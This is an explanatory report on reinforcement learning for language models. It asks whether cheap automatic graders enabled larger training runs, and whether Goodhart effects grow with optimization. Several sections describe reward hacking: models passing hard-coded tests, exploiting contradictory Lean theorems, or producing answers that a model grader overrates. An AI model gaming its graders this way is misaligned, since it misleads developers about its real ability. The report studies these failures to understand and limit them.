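# Automatic grading and the growth of reinforcement-learning compute: did cheap rewards allow larger training runs, and do larger runs worsen Goodhart effects?

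## How language models are trained against a grade

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by grading its attempts at a task and updating it to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, at first used it as a short final stage of training. Since late 2024 they have used far more computation for it, mostly on mathematics, programming and other work that a second program can grade.

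That change raises two questions. The first is whether automatic grading made the larger training runs possible, since no person has to read each answer. The second is whether larger runs worsen an old problem. A score rarely captures a task perfectly, so a model trained hard on the score may earn higher scores without getting better at the task. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. Automatic grading could explain the growth without doing extra harm, or the harm could grow with the size of the run whether people or software assign the grades.

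### Pretraining and the reinforcement-learning stage

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers feed a language model a very large body of writing and adjust its parameters so that it gives a higher probability to whichever token (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their OpenAI team narrowed the difference with further training, and the resulting models, called InstructGPT, set the pattern for what the field now calls post-training.

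Nathan Lambert (2026) lists three post-training methods in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) use grades instead of examples, and differ mainly in where the grade comes from.

Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. A rollout is one complete answer, including its reasoning and any actions taken to produce it. Rollout times vary widely by task. On one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, according to a chart in Lambert's talk, the median rollout took 2 minutes for instruction following, 7 minutes for mathematics and science, and 93 minutes for software engineering.

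Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes the training cycle as sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model toward the correct ones, and repeating. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way straight after pretraining. Each step used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 graded answers. The run lasted 10,400 steps, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), for a total of about 5.3 million graded answers. Over the run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

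### One update, worked through

Take one question and eight rollouts, and suppose that the grader accepts three of them. An accepted rollout earns a reward of 1 and a rejected one earns 0, so the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The update does not use the raw reward. It uses the advantage, which is the amount by which a rollout beat or missed the average of its group:

advantage = reward − mean reward of the group

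The three accepted rollouts each have an advantage of 1 − 0.375 = +0.625, and the five rejected rollouts each have an advantage of 0 − 0.375 = −0.375. The advantages sum to zero, because 3 × 0.625 and 5 × 0.375 both equal 1.875.

For each rollout, the training algorithm then computes the change to the model's parameters that would make that rollout more likely. It multiplies each change by the rollout's advantage and adds up the results. The resulting update makes accepted rollouts more likely and rejected ones less likely. Where the same wording appears in both kinds, the two effects partly cancel.

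Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, recommend using this subtraction alone. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example the standard deviation is 0.484, so the advantages become +1.29 and −0.77. Liu and colleagues object that the division gives extra weight to questions that nearly every rollout gets right or nearly every rollout gets wrong.

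Most algorithms keep each update small by no longer raising a token's probability once it has grown by about 20%. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.01, which can rise only to 0.012. Large changes in behavior build up over thousands of updates.

Each rollout also gets a single grade. If one of the three accepted rollouts contains an algebra mistake but reaches the right number by luck, its advantage is still +0.625, and the update reinforces the mistake along with the rest of the answer.

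If the grader accepts all eight rollouts, the mean is 1, every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if it rejects all eight, because every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. *RePO* (2025) lists this as a drawback of group-based training on tasks that are too easy or too hard. If each rollout succeeds independently with probability p, a group of eight contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for a question the model solves half the time and about 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

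The problem grows as training succeeds, because the model answers more questions correctly in every rollout. *DAPO* discards every question whose rollouts all pass or all fail, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Adding this step raised the system's AIME score from 42 to 50. A long run therefore needs not only a grader but also a supply of questions that the current model solves some of the time.

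### Where the grade comes from

A person can give the grade. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7, and used those ratings to evaluate their models. But every rollout needs a score during training, and the team used a reward model to give those scores.

A reward model is trained to score answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt, giving 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers fitted the reward model so that the difference between two answers' scores gives the log-odds that a person prefers the first. A one-point lead therefore means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring answer. Reinforcement learning against such a score is called RLHF. It suits requests such as Lambert's example, "explain opportunity cost", where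 clarity and helpfulness matter and no single answer is correct.

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a rollout, and training on its decisions is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, when a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, it puts its final answer in a marked box, and the verifier checks whether the box contains 77. For code, the verifier usually runs tests. Lambert gives the example of a function that should return the nth Fibonacci number, with three tests that check whether it returns 0 for 0, 1 for 1 and 55 for 10.

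A function that only stored those three results would also pass. An answer that the verifier accepts although it fails the intended task is an accepted error, which many papers call a hack. Verifiers can also reject a correct answer because it is in an unexpected format. To avoid this, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite questions so that every answer was a whole number. Where the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the new question asked for a + b + c. The verifier can read this answer easily, but it will also accept three wrong numbers that have the right sum.

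Many training runs mix these sources. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek used fixed rules on mathematics, code and logic, and reward models on general requests. The preferences used to train its helpfulness model came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than human raters. Lambert notes that current training relies heavily on language models as graders wherever a program cannot check the answer. This grading is automatic because no person judges each rollout, but the grader is a learned model, so it probably has more in common with a reward model than with a test suite. "Automatic grading" below means grading by verifiers unless the text names a model as the grader.

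### Compute and optimization pressure

RL compute is the computation used for reinforcement learning, including the generation of rollouts but excluding pretraining. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* describes a tenfold increase in the company's own RL compute.

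Compute measures what a run uses up. It does not measure how far the run has moved the policy toward high scores, which is what researchers mean by optimization pressure. For that they usually take the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting model:

KL = average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)) over answers y from the trained policy

Here π(y) is the probability of an answer y after training, and π₀(y) is its probability before training. If the policy is unchanged, the KL divergence is zero. KL divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

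Suppose that 37.5% of the starting model's answers to a question pass, and that training removes all the failing answers and leaves the passing ones in their old proportions. Each passing answer is now 1/0.375, or 2.67, times as likely, so the KL divergence from the starting model is ln 2.67 = 0.98 nats. This is the smallest divergence that gives a perfect score on that question.

Another method, which needs no training, is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) calculate the resulting KL divergence from the original model as ln n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 1.2 nats for the best of 8 answers and about 10 for the best of 60,000. They also found that reinforcement learning required far more KL than this selection method for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare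 different methods. Changes unrelated to the score can increase KL, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behavior a lot.

In RLHF, developers often subtract from the reward a penalty for the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. A reward model is accurate mainly on answers like those in its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy's answers close to them. Many RLVR systems drop the penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule-based verifier avoids this problem because a rule applies equally well to unfamiliar answers, and Lambert describes models as robust to over-optimization on mathematics and code. The argument holds for errors that a learned grader makes on unfamiliar answers, but it does not cover a flaw that was in the verifier from the start, like the three Fibonacci tests. A policy that can move far from the starting model may come to exploit such a flaw even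 if the starting model almost never did.

### Proxy, true objective and Goodhart's law

The score that training maximizes is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the developers wanted the score to measure, such as working code or a sound proof. Goodhart's law concerns the relation between the two and is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about the idea in 1975 in connection with monetary policy.

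A Goodhart effect is any loss of agreement between a proxy and the true objective that comes from optimizing the proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Marks are a fair proxy for knowledge because students who know a subject tend to do well in the exam. But students under enough pressure to get high marks may also cheat, which raises their marks without increasing their knowledge.

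Measuring such an effect requires a second score that the model is not trained to increase. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained proxy reward models on its preferences, and tracked the gold score while optimizing against the proxies. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters.

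People who claim that Goodhart effects worsen with more training can mean any of three things. This table illustrates them with invented figures.

| Point in training | Answers the verifier accepts | Answers that do the intended task | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 38% | 2 points |
| Early | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| Middle | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Late | 95% | 30% | 65 points |

Between the start and the early point, the gap between proxy and true score widens, but the model still improves by 17 points. The verifier overstates this gain, so the developers lose an accurate picture of the model's progress. A gap can widen forever without other harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) includes a mathematical model in which the proxy equals the goal plus an error, and the goal and the error both follow bell curves. If the two are independent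 and the goal has twice the variance of the error, then under strong selection each extra point of proxy adds about two-thirds of a point to the goal. The gap and the goal both grow without limit, which Majka and El-Mhamdi call the benign case.

By the middle of the run, the true score has fallen from its peak of 55% to 50%, so stopping earlier would have produced a better model. Karwowski and colleagues measured this kind of drop and found it in 19.3% of their experiments, which used small simulated environments such as grids and random decision problems. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward.

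At the late point, the true score is 30%, below the 38% at which training began, so the developers would have done better to skip this stage. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reserve the term "reward hacking" for this outcome. They also require that the proxy correlated with the true reward under the starting policy, since otherwise it was never a reasonable proxy. Average vehicle speed, for instance, is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally. The middle row of the table would not count as reward hacking under this definition, even though the true score has fallen from an earlier high. In the more extreme "strong" case in Majka and El-Mhamdi, the goal falls to its minimum as the proxy rises.

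If the true score falls below its starting level, it is also below its peak, and if it falls while the proxy rises, the gap between them widens. But the true score can be below its peak and still above its starting level, and the gap can widen while both scores rise, so a wider gap alone doesn't show that further training harmed the model.

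## What limited reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement-learning runs on human preferences were small. Ouyang and colleagues report that training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is one day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3, the model they started from, took 3,640. The reinforcement-learning stage therefore used 1.6% as much computation, and part of that went to training on pretraining text again so that the model would not lose older skills.

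Reinforcement learning from human feedback was limited more by how far a policy could move before its reward model stopped giving accurate scores than by the cost of human judgments. Those judgments were expensive, but the expense did not grow with each rollout.

### The price of a comparison

Published prices for one human judgment vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives $0.10 to $0.70 for comparing two answers, which took an annotator 10 seconds to 5 minutes. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) estimates $0.67, and *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.50 to $1.00 for annotating one example. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives 6.3 yuan per pair, a little under a dollar, but that pays for three annotators.

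The highest figure is for Meta's Llama 2. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for its chat models. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, repeats an estimate from the newsletter Interconnects that these labels cost about $8 million, which works out at about $5.64 each. Meta's comparisons took more work than most because annotators wrote the prompts themselves, held conversations that averaged 3.9 turns, and rated how strongly they preferred the chosen answer.

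The $8 million for labels is an outsider's estimate, but it makes the premise plausible. Pretraining all the Llama 2 models took 3.3 million GPU-hours, or $6.6 million at an assumed $2 per hour, so the labels may have cost as much as the pretraining computation.

For InstructGPT, contractors ranked answers to 33,207 training prompts. Each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million, although ranking nine answers is much less work than judging 36 separate pairs. Ouyang and colleagues put the combined cost of their data and computation at a fraction of GPT-3's cost. They still had only one contractor label most comparisons, citing cost. Their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so second opinions would have been useful.

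If people had needed to grade every rollout, the price of human labels would have kept training runs small. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million graded answers. At $0.67 each, human grades would have cost $3.6 million, compared with $200,000 for the run's 100,000 GPU-hours at $2 per hour. Human grading would also have been slow. The annotation team in *Skywork-Reward-V2* had fewer than 20 people and produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgments a week. Even at the faster rate, that team would have needed 34 years to produce 5.3 million judgments.

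### Reusing labels through a reward model

RLHF avoids this expense, because the reward model grades the rollouts and people label only its training data. With M comparisons and N rollouts, the cost is roughly:

total cost = M × price of a comparison + N × cost of generating and scoring a rollout

Running more rollouts does not require more human labels. InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,144 prompts with no human labels, and the reward model graded 256,000 rollouts. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and the largest policy had 175 billion, so scoring one of that policy's answers took much less computation than writing it. Ouyang and colleagues could have doubled the length of the run without buying another label.

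Meta got even fewer rollouts from its labels. Touvron and colleagues ran the final reinforcement-learning stage for 200 to 400 updates of 512 rollouts each, or about 102,000 to 205,000 rollouts per model. An update of the largest model took about 330 seconds, so its run lasted 18 to 37 hours. By then, annotators had compared about 2.8 million answers, more than the reward models graded in this stage, although Meta had also used the reward models earlier to pick the best of several answers as training examples.

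Meta decided when to stop each run based on the model's results on held-out prompts. If labels had been the only scarce input, it would have had good reason to use them on many more rollouts.

Touvron and colleagues write that the reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" as training moves the policy away from the answers on which the reward model was trained. Meta therefore collected new comparisons of its latest models' answers every week and retrained the reward models on them.

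The reward models were also less accurate when the answers were similar. On Meta's helpfulness data, when annotators rated one answer significantly better, the helpfulness model picked that answer 80.7% of the time. When annotators found the difference negligible or were unsure, accuracy fell to 54.7%, close to chance. As training makes a policy's answers more uniform, more pairs of its answers probably fall into this harder group.

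Touvron and colleagues at Meta found no divergence between their reward model and human preferences when they checked with another reward model, trained on public data. They suggest that regularly updating the reward model may have prevented divergence. This result is consistent with the reward model being accurate only within a limited range, but it does not show where the limit lies.

### Where the true score peaks

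Gao and colleagues measured that limit in 2022. They used InstructGPT's reward model as the "gold" model in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive. They scored 100,000 pairs of answers with it and labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing.

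"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each of several proxy reward models, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the answer the proxy scored highest out of n. In both cases, the score from a "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgment, rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two formulas fit the gold score well. They use d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's score to zero:

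best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The researchers fitted the coefficients a and b separately for each method. A higher a gives a larger gain at a given distance, and a higher b makes the gain decline sooner.

The score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the score is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·ln d − b, so the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the score is b times that distance.

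Some invented coefficients show how this works. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 answers. At d = 4, or 16 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. For reinforcement learning with a = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = 4.5, or 20 nats. Reducing b to 0.3 moves the peak to d = 10.3, or 106 nats. A moderately better reward model can therefore support much more optimization.

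Both formulas are empirical, and the best-of-n formula has been tested more strictly. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails near the start of training.

As reward models grew, b fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a single value of a fit every size, so larger models did better almost entirely because erosion was slower, as in the example above.

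More preference data also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same labels barely helped. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, where lower is better and random guessing scores 0.693. Four passes gave 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Developers can use a trained reward model on as many rollouts as they like, but they need new labels to make a better one.

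Policy size mattered less, though the comparison covered only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

A KL penalty did not extend the useful range either. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not change the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds more widely, the penalties in InstructGPT and Llama 2 kept the policy within the range where the reward model was accurate without extending that range.

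Two kinds of error can explain the shape of the curves. One is ordinary noise in the proxy, which slows the rise of the gold score but, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, never makes it fall. Noise that produces occasional extreme errors can have a different effect. The other kind appears when the policy's answers no longer resemble the reward model's training data. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained on data in which longer answers are always better, which keeps rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to this second kind of error, which new labels on the policy's current answers directly remedy.

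They also calculated what such relabeling could achieve. Suppose that developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the final score is:

R(d) = d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k)

With k rounds of labels, the peak is at d = k·e^(a/b − 1), which is k times as far from the starting policy as with one round. On this calculation, the cost of labels rises with the distance the policy moves, but not with the number of rollouts. Gao and colleagues did not test the assumptions, and they expect the formula to fail if the stages become too short.

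The gold model in these experiments is only a stand-in for people. The results leave out any difference between what annotators choose and what they want, and a proxy may share more errors with another reward model than with a human judge.

### What additional labels buy

In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues supplied a formula for the part that had lacked one, the dependence on the number of comparisons. Their mathematical model treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy cannot exceed:

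σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms in the braces sets the limit.

The second term comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of these. The highest of m draws from a bell curve lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average. The first term is similar, since using K nats is roughly like choosing among e^K answers. Aouad and colleagues also show that this growth rate can be reached, by constructing a set of comparisons and a proxy whose gain grows as fast as the bound.

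The useful KL divergence therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. Collecting ten times as many labels adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. The table shows this for the simplest case, p = 1, with labels that cost $0.67 each.

| Comparisons | Cost of labels | Useful KL (about ln M) | Possible gain, relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $670 | 6.9 nats | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | $6,700 | 9.2 nats | 1.15 |
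| 100,000 | $67,000 | 11.5 nats | 1.29 |
| 1,000,000 | $670,000 | 13.8 nats | 1.41 |
| 10,000,000 | $6,700,000 | 16.1 nats | 1.53 |

The price of labels therefore matters again. A developer who wants to optimize harder needs more labels to make the extra optimization worthwhile, and each additional 2.3 nats costs ten times as much as the last. Going from one million comparisons to ten million costs another $6 million and raises the possible gain by about 8%. At that rate a developer might well stop, even though it could run more rollouts without buying more labels.

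The experiments support the logarithmic pattern. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on M comparisons from their gold model, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which logarithmic form is better for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(ln M) fit better. The pattern also held when the researchers added enough noise to change about a third of the labels.

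These tests used best-of-n selection and a mathematical reweighting of answers that approximates the result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They involved no human labels and no actual reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning requires more KL divergence for the same effect, so the KL values in the table, given in nats, do not apply directly to a real training run. The researchers also increased the number of comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so some of the benefit may come from covering more subjects.

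The proof also assumes that developers choose all the pairs in advance, without knowing the rewards. Meta's weekly labeling broke that assumption, because its annotators compared answers from models that earlier labels had improved. In the staged calculation by Gao and colleagues, the useful distance grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is far better than logarithmic growth. The two results are compatible, and they suggest that a given number of labels is more useful when developers collect them in stages, although training then has to wait for annotators in each round.

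### Labels from AI models

If the price of human labels was the main limit, cheaper labels should have led to longer runs. AI-generated preferences, a cheaper substitute, offer a way to test this. According to Lee and colleagues, Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI was the first to use them for reinforcement learning. Anthropic trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences.

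Lee and colleagues at Google then compared human and AI preferences directly, training one policy with a reward model fitted to human preferences and another with a reward model fitted to a language model's preferences. Human judges preferred the first policy's summaries to the starting model's 73% of the time, and the second policy's 71% of the time. For helpful dialogue the figures were 64% and 63%, and neither difference was statistically significant. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the second policy's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the first's.

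AI labels were also much cheaper. Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06, about a tenth of the price of a human label. The gap is wider in *HRLAIF*, where an AI model labeled all nine answers to a prompt for 0.32 yuan, while paying people to judge a single pair cost 6.3 yuan.

There is little public evidence on whether cheap AI labels led any developer to lengthen its reinforcement-learning runs. The Google experiment compared two sources of labels, so it doesn't test this. The timing suggests the effect wasn't large, since cheap AI labels were available by 2023 but RL compute only began growing rapidly in late 2024. Lambert traces that growth to OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which learned from verifiable rewards. The timing is weak evidence, however, because Lambert also reports signs that reinforcement learning for reasoning only became practical with the leading models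 of about 2024. Earlier models might have gained little from longer runs under any grader.

Cheaper labels alone would probably not have changed much. A reward model trained on AI preferences still learns from a fixed set of answers, and Lee and colleagues note that it becomes "stale" as the policy changes. If the formula from Aouad and colleagues applies, a tenfold fall in price buys ten times as many labels, which allow only 2.3 more nats of useful optimization.

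AI labels also introduce errors. In *HRLAIF*, the basic labeling method was markedly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions, and the researchers had to add steps for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Developers later ran their longest training with verifiers on mathematics, among other subjects. People remained important even where AI did most of the labeling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human annotators fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs and software curated tens of millions more, but the human-verified pairs accounted for most of the improvement.

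Lee and colleagues tried to avoid reward-model staleness by replacing the reward model with a language model that rated every rollout from 1 to 10 during training. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time. This method needs no preference data or reward-model retraining, but a full language model must rate every rollout. The policy can still learn to produce answers that the rating model overrates.

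DeepSeek could also produce preferences cheaply with its own models, yet it kept to fixed rules for R1-Zero's reasoning. In its report on R1-Zero and R1, DeepSeek explains that learned reward models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes more computing resources and complicates the training process. These reasons concern how long a reward model stays accurate and what it takes to replace one, not the price of human labels.

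## What automatic grading makes cheap and what still costs money

A verifier needs no preference labels, and developers don't have to retrain it whenever the policy changes. But they have to decide in advance what counts as success and express it in a form a program can apply. The type of grader determines how much of the task the program can check.

### Matching an answer to a key

For mathematics, the usual verifier finds the final answer in the policy's output, puts it into a standard format and compares it with a stored answer. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the verifier first removed the policy's reasoning, then used SymPy (an algebra program) or Math-Verify (an answer-checking library) to compare the rest with the stored answer. A match earned +1 and anything else −1.

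In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four matchers. One of them makes up to three comparisons. It first looks for identical text, so a key of 1/2 matches "1/2". It then accepts any number within 0.01% of the key, such as 0.5. Finally, it uses SymPy to check whether two expressions are equal, as (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1 are. The tests ran on ordinary processors with a five-second limit per check, so each grade cost a small fraction of a cent.

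Matchers reject many correct answers. Xin rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms, and the four matchers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. With Math-Verify's default settings, spacing and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a period after a correct answer could cause a rejection. Rule-based matchers also struggle to treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal, according to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025).

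Matchers can also accept wrong answers. One matcher's 0.01% tolerance made it accept every whole number that was off by one when the key was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for a key of 10,000. It rejected off-by-one answers for smaller keys, and the other three matchers rejected them all. Even a perfect matcher checks only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it.

### Running code against tests

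The verifier grades a software repair by applying the policy's changes to an isolated copy of the project, called a sandbox, and running the project's tests. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes a procedure in which a repair succeeds if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

The grade covers only the behavior that the tests check, not readability, design or untested inputs. Xin cites Rajan's 2026 finding that incorrect repairs passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software repairs.

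Running the tests is cheap, but the sandbox may have to stay open for the whole rollout. At an assumed $0.05 per processor core per hour, a four-core sandbox costs about $0.31 for 93 minutes, the median length of a software-engineering rollout in Lambert's chart. The policy would need the sandbox even if a person graded the result. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) notes that most sandboxes run on servers without GPUs and slow rollouts can leave expensive hardware idle.

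### Checking a formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs as code. Its checker confirms that each step of a new proof follows from axioms and theorems it has already accepted. A grader built on Lean must also reject proofs that add new axioms or use Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Checking a proof takes processor time, which grows with the proof's length and complexity.

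Unlike answer matching, this check covers the whole argument, but it cannot establish that the formal theorem means what its author intended. Suppose someone translates a theorem about a number n into Lean and mistakenly assumes both n > 5 and n < 3. No number meets both conditions, so any conclusion follows, and the policy can earn full reward with a proof of a few lines. Such mistakes may be common. Xin cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, whose automatic checks produced 4,833 findings. Someone has to compare a formal theorem with the original to be sure that they match.

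### Scoring with a rubric

Medical advice and business reports have no answer key, so developers can write a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and have a language model decide which criteria an answer meets. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising emergency care and 3 for asking when the pain began, and deduct 4 for recommending a drug without a warning. An answer that advises emergency care but recommends a drug without a warning earns 1 point out of 8, a reward of 0.125.

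Writing rubrics takes expertise. According to Patel and AJ, OpenAI recruited more than 260 physicians to write them for HealthBench, its test of medical answers. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel reported that people still wrote most rubrics, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

The grader reads the full answer but cannot verify factual claims unless developers give it references or a search tool. Qualities missing from the rubric don't affect the score. The grader is also a learned model, so it makes its own errors.

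Developers can also give a model grader an answer key. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared Math-Verify with two model graders by using each to train the same 4-billion-parameter model. A strong model grader mattered most when the answers were hard to check with rules.

### The cost of 15 million grades

The longest run in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* took 100,000 GPU-hours. It made 7,400 updates with a batch size of 2,048 answers, so it required about 15.2 million grades. Most of the study's runs graded 768 answers per update.

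In the study's standard setup, 64 of 80 GPUs generated answers and the rest updated the model. At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, generation cost about $320,000. The table compares this with the cost of four ways of grading the same answers. The price of a human judgment is an estimate by Lee and colleagues, and the other prices and quantities are assumptions.

| Work | Assumption | Cost per answer | Cost of 15.2 million |
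|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the answer | 80,000 GPU-hours at $4 | 2.1 cents | $320,000 |
| Grading by a person | $0.67 per judgment | 67 cents | $10.2 million |
| Grading by a model with a rubric | Reads 3,000 tokens at $0.50 per million and writes 500 at $2 per million | 0.25 cents | $38,000 |
| Grading by a reward model | 8 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens, 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second | 0.03 cents | $4,300 |
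| Grading by an answer matcher | 5 seconds on one processor core at $0.05 per hour | 0.007 cents | $1,050 |

The reward-model figure uses the rule that a model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads. That gives 1.28 × 10¹⁴ operations per answer, or about a quarter of a second on one GPU. Generation takes far longer because the policy writes its tokens one after another.

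Human grading would cost about 32 times as much as generating the answers. Replacing a reward model with a matcher saves only about $3,300, or 1% of the cost of generation. The batch size is slightly uncertain, because one sentence in the study describes it as 2,048 prompts rather than 2,048 answers. If it means prompts, with 16 answers each, the run would have needed 242 million grades, human grading would cost $162 million, and replacing the reward model would save about 16% of the cost of generation.

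A reward model's larger expense is its training data. One million human comparisons would cost $670,000, about twice as much as generating all the answers. Rubric grading can also become expensive if the grader reasons at length. A grader that writes 5,000 tokens per answer instead of 500 would cost about 1.2 cents per grade, more than half the cost of generating an answer.

### Writing and maintaining the tasks

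With a verifier, nobody judges the policy's answers during training, and nobody has to compare sample answers beforehand to train a reward model. People still choose the tasks and decide what counts as success, by writing the key, the tests, the formal theorem or the rubric. With T different tasks and N rollouts, the cost is roughly:

total cost = T × price of a task and its grader + N × cost of generating and grading a rollout

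The price of a task varies widely. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, cost roughly $138,000 and used roughly 127,000 GPU-hours to build, or $1.34 and 1.2 GPU-hours per problem. Building it used more GPU-hours than the 100,000-hour training run above, though the chips may differ.

Tasks for agents cost far more. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at companies that sell training environments. An environment combines tasks with the software needed to attempt and grade them. Several interviewees said a task costs $200 to $2,000. A replica of a website for agents to practice on costs about $20,000, and one interviewee said a good replica of a complex product such as Slack costs about $300,000.

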